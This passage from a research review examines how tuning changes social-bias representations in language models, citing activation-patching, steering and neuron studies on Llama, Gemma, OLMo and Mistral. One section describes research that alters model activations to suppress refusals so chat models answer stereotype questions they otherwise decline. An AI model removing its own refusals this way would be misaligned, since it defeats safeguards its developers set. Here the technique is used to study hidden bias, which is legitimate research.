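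Sun and colleagues looked for this inside the smaller Llama 3 8B with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They ran the model on an implicit prompt and saved its activation at the word "black" or "white" at a given layer. They then asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, and replaced the placeholder's activation with the saved one. If the saved activation represents race, "race" should become a more likely answer. Their score is the change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers, so a positive score means a shift towards "color".

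| Words in the implicit prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" alone | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same words, marked as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

Sun and colleagues propose that the tuned model's safeguards respond to race, so they stay inactive when the model represents "black" and "white" as colours. To test this, they took activations from a prompt that presented the words as races and inserted them into the implicit prompts, ten layers at a time. The tuned 8B model's stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Changes to the early layers had the most effect, and changes after layer 18 had little or none. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treat the words as racial lowered the figure to 42.4%.

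These results support a loss of distinctions when a word is ambiguous. The base model keeps both meanings about equally available, while the tuned model mostly drops one. Across contexts, however, the tuned model separates race from colour far more sharply. Its scores range from −0.345 to 0.189, while the base model's scores all lie within 0.02 of one another. The test may account for part of this difference, because it relies on the model answering a multiple-choice question, which base models tend to do less reliably.

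The study doesn't test whether different biases merge, since it covers only race. A model could interpret "black" as a colour while its stereotype directions for race and gender remain as far apart as before.

The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Sun and colleagues measured the contrast between explicit and implicit bias in the 70B model but studied the internals of the 8B model. The tuned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it lacks the low explicit bias that is half of the pattern the mechanism is supposed to explain. They also count any pairing as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. Some of the implicit bias may therefore come from associations with the colour black, such as darkness, although those could still do harm when "black" refers to people.

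### Biases that refusals hide

Later measurements on the same model support Lu and Rimsky's other main claim, that stereotypes persist beneath the refusals. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of ten chat models to make them refuse less, then had them choose between demographic groups in multiple-choice questions. The 4,800 questions cover 16 categories, such as nationality and religion, with ten groups in each. One asks which nationality is most likely to excel as a healthcare scammer.

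Llama 2 7B Chat ordinarily gave a usable answer to 19.6% of the questions, and the 13B version to 17.8%. With refusals reduced, the figures rose to 100% and 99.3%. A question counted as answered if any of several attempts worked, so a single attempt would have succeeded less often. All ten models favoured some groups over others by more than chance would explain. Of the four Llama models, Llama 2 7B Chat had the smallest gap between the most and least chosen groups, though Llama 3 8B showed less bias on a second measure.

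Himelstein and colleagues argue that their intervention exposes existing preferences without adding new ones. As one check, they ran BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar bias scores with and without the intervention. But refusals on ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so few answers could have changed. The scores could have stayed stable even if the intervention distorted the answers it released.

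They did not study base models or compare directions for different biases. In Llama 2 7B Chat, they found that activations for StereoSet prompts pointed less towards refusal than activations for the new questions did. Most of Lu and Rimsky's questions came from StereoSet, so this is another reason, though a weak one, to doubt that refusal is what their bias vectors share.

### How much does tuning change?

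The developers of OLMo 2, an open family of models, published checkpoints from each stage of training, which Meta did not do for Llama 2 7B. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used these checkpoints to track bias scores on StereoSet and a similar dataset, CrowS-Pairs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the scores rose mostly in the first 7% of pretraining. They then stayed nearly level through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, with small shifts for some types of bias.

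Yahia and colleagues also tested whether base and tuned models represent stereotypes interchangeably, using three pairs of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the word for a social group, which disrupted the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence. They then restored the original activation at one word and layer and measured how much of the preference returned. In the tuned model, activations from the base model restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own, and the tuned model's activations worked similarly in the base model. They concluded that tuning preserves the bias representations a model acquires in pretraining.

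This is evidence against a wholesale reorganisation, but it is compatible with the change Lu and Rimsky reported. Each bias vector would need to rotate only slightly to produce that change, and activations from one model might still work in the other. Yahia and colleagues also measured the probability of whole sentences, so the model never had to refuse or lecture. If the chat model's bias vectors are similar because they partly encode preparation to refuse or lecture, this test would not detect it. The experiments covered gender, race and profession, but the main results do not compare the directions for these biases with one another.

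Two studies of model behaviour also suggest that tuning leaves much of a model's bias in place. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives Llama 3 8B preference training with and without supervised fine-tuning first. Preference training did not meaningfully change the model's covert biases, and fine-tuning beforehand seemed to harden them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scores the expertise in models' answers to prompts that mention demographic groups. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but mostly kept the groups in the same order.

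Tuning has a much larger effect on some tendencies that are not social biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines seven ways a cue in the prompt, such as an answer suggested by the user, can sway a model. In four of the five models, the base version changed its answers only 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned version. Tuning amplified the direction behind this behaviour three- to fivefold and reoriented it.

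Amplification on that scale would leave the base model's vectors much noisier, and that noise could produce most of the gap Lu and Rimsky found between the models. In the earlier worked example, halving the length of the base model's true vectors lowered the measured cosine from 0.80 to 0.58. With the same invented values, vectors a third as long would give 0.41, and vectors a fifth as long would give 0.22.

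Stereotypes probably need less amplification than these cue-driven tendencies, since models already have them early in pretraining. Noise is also still a poor explanation for the gender and religion results.

### Do different biases share parts of a model?

Among later studies, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing Lu and Rimsky's similarity claim, though it examines individual neurons, the units inside each layer, instead of directions. Gamboa, Feng and Lee studied seven kinds of bias in three tuned models. For each kind, they picked the 500 neurons that contributed most to the model's preference for the more stereotyped answer, then counted how many neurons each pair of biases shared.

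The overlap between biases ranged from 11.4% to 77.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 31.0% to 80.8% in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons of this type, so two random sets of 500 would share about 0.1%, far less than even the least related biases do. The pattern differed between the models, with gender having the third-highest average overlap of the seven biases in Llama and the lowest in Gemma.

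As with the cosines, exceeding chance is weak evidence of a link specific to bias. Every question used the same fill-in-the-blank format and asked for a word that usually named a social group, so neurons that handle the format or the naming of groups could appear in all seven sets. When Gamboa and colleagues switched off the bias neurons in Llama, its bias score dropped by 85%, but its accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 53.5% to 43.2%, so some of these neurons evidently affect more than bias. A comparison with sets of neurons for harmless preferences, found with the same format, would show how much of the overlap is about bias. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning increased the overlap.

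In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) had the materials for a more direct test. The team, which includes the researchers behind the Mistral refusal example, made eight bias vectors for Mistral 7B Instruct, each from 300 pairs of BBQ questions and answers. They steered the model towards the less stereotyped answers and tested each vector on new questions about the same kind of bias.

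| Test | Kinds of bias | Average gain (percentage points) | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 8 | 12.8 | Religion +6.8, age +26.8 |
| CLEAR-Bias, which uses adversarial prompts | 6 | 8.3 | Race +3.8, gender +15.7 |
| StereoSet | 3 | 1.1 | Religion −4.1, gender +4.3 |

The vectors transferred well to CLEAR-Bias but barely to StereoSet, where the religion vector made the score worse. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 50.7% to 46.8%. The transfer tests were between datasets for the same kind of bias. The paper reports no cosine similarities between the eight vectors and no test of one bias's vector on another bias, such as the age vector on questions about race. It leaves interactions between biases to future work.

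Such a test would need care, because the vectors may share something other than bias. Half of the BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, and for those the correct choice is an option such as "Can't answer". In the paper's example, steering moved the model from blaming a driver named David Li to choosing that option. All eight vectors might therefore partly encode a general tendency to admit uncertainty, which would make them similar and effective on one another's questions.

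Biases also may not rise and fall together. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports, according to its subtitle, that reducing one bias can make others worse. It computes a separate direction for each kind of bias, but from pairs such as "He is" and "She is". Its directions therefore separate social groups, while Lu and Rimsky's separate stereotyped from anti-stereotyped answers, so the relationships among directions could be quite different in the two studies.

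### Does a single bias have a single representation?

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that a model's representation of racial bias is only partly consistent across contexts. Comparing the race vector with the gender vector assumes that it is largely consistent. Nguyen and Tan had Gemma 2B Instruct decide on college and job applications in which only the applicant's name suggested a race. In the admissions task, the model accepted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names.

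They then searched for a "race subspace", a set of 500 directions in the model's 2,048-dimensional activations where swapping values between two applicants should change the decision in the same way as swapping their names. It did so in up to 85% of test cases. To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. This lowered the bias score for admissions from 13.5 to 5.8, on a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 50.

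The admissions subspace also helped with hiring decisions, where it cut the score from 7.3 to 2.7. Removing a random subspace of the same size cut the score to 4.0, so much of the improvement was not specific to race, though Nguyen and Tan count the result as a success. The intervention worked less well under other changes to the task. When the applicant's details came as a bulleted list instead of running text, it cut acceptances from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, it cut the score from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the model's entire activation at that layer did almost as well. In Llama 3.2 3B, the race subspace carried over even less.

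Lu and Rimsky found a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the representations of gender and race bias using A/B questions. If a bulleted list is enough to disrupt the representation of race, that similarity may not hold in ordinary conversation.

The pattern may not hold across model families either. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) finds that Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 treat racial groups equally in their decisions but still have internal representations of race that can change those decisions. Steering worked best on approvals for White-associated applicants in Gemma and on decisions about Black-associated applicants in Qwen. It also worked best at different depths in the two models. In Llama 3.1, the same steering mostly made the output incoherent.
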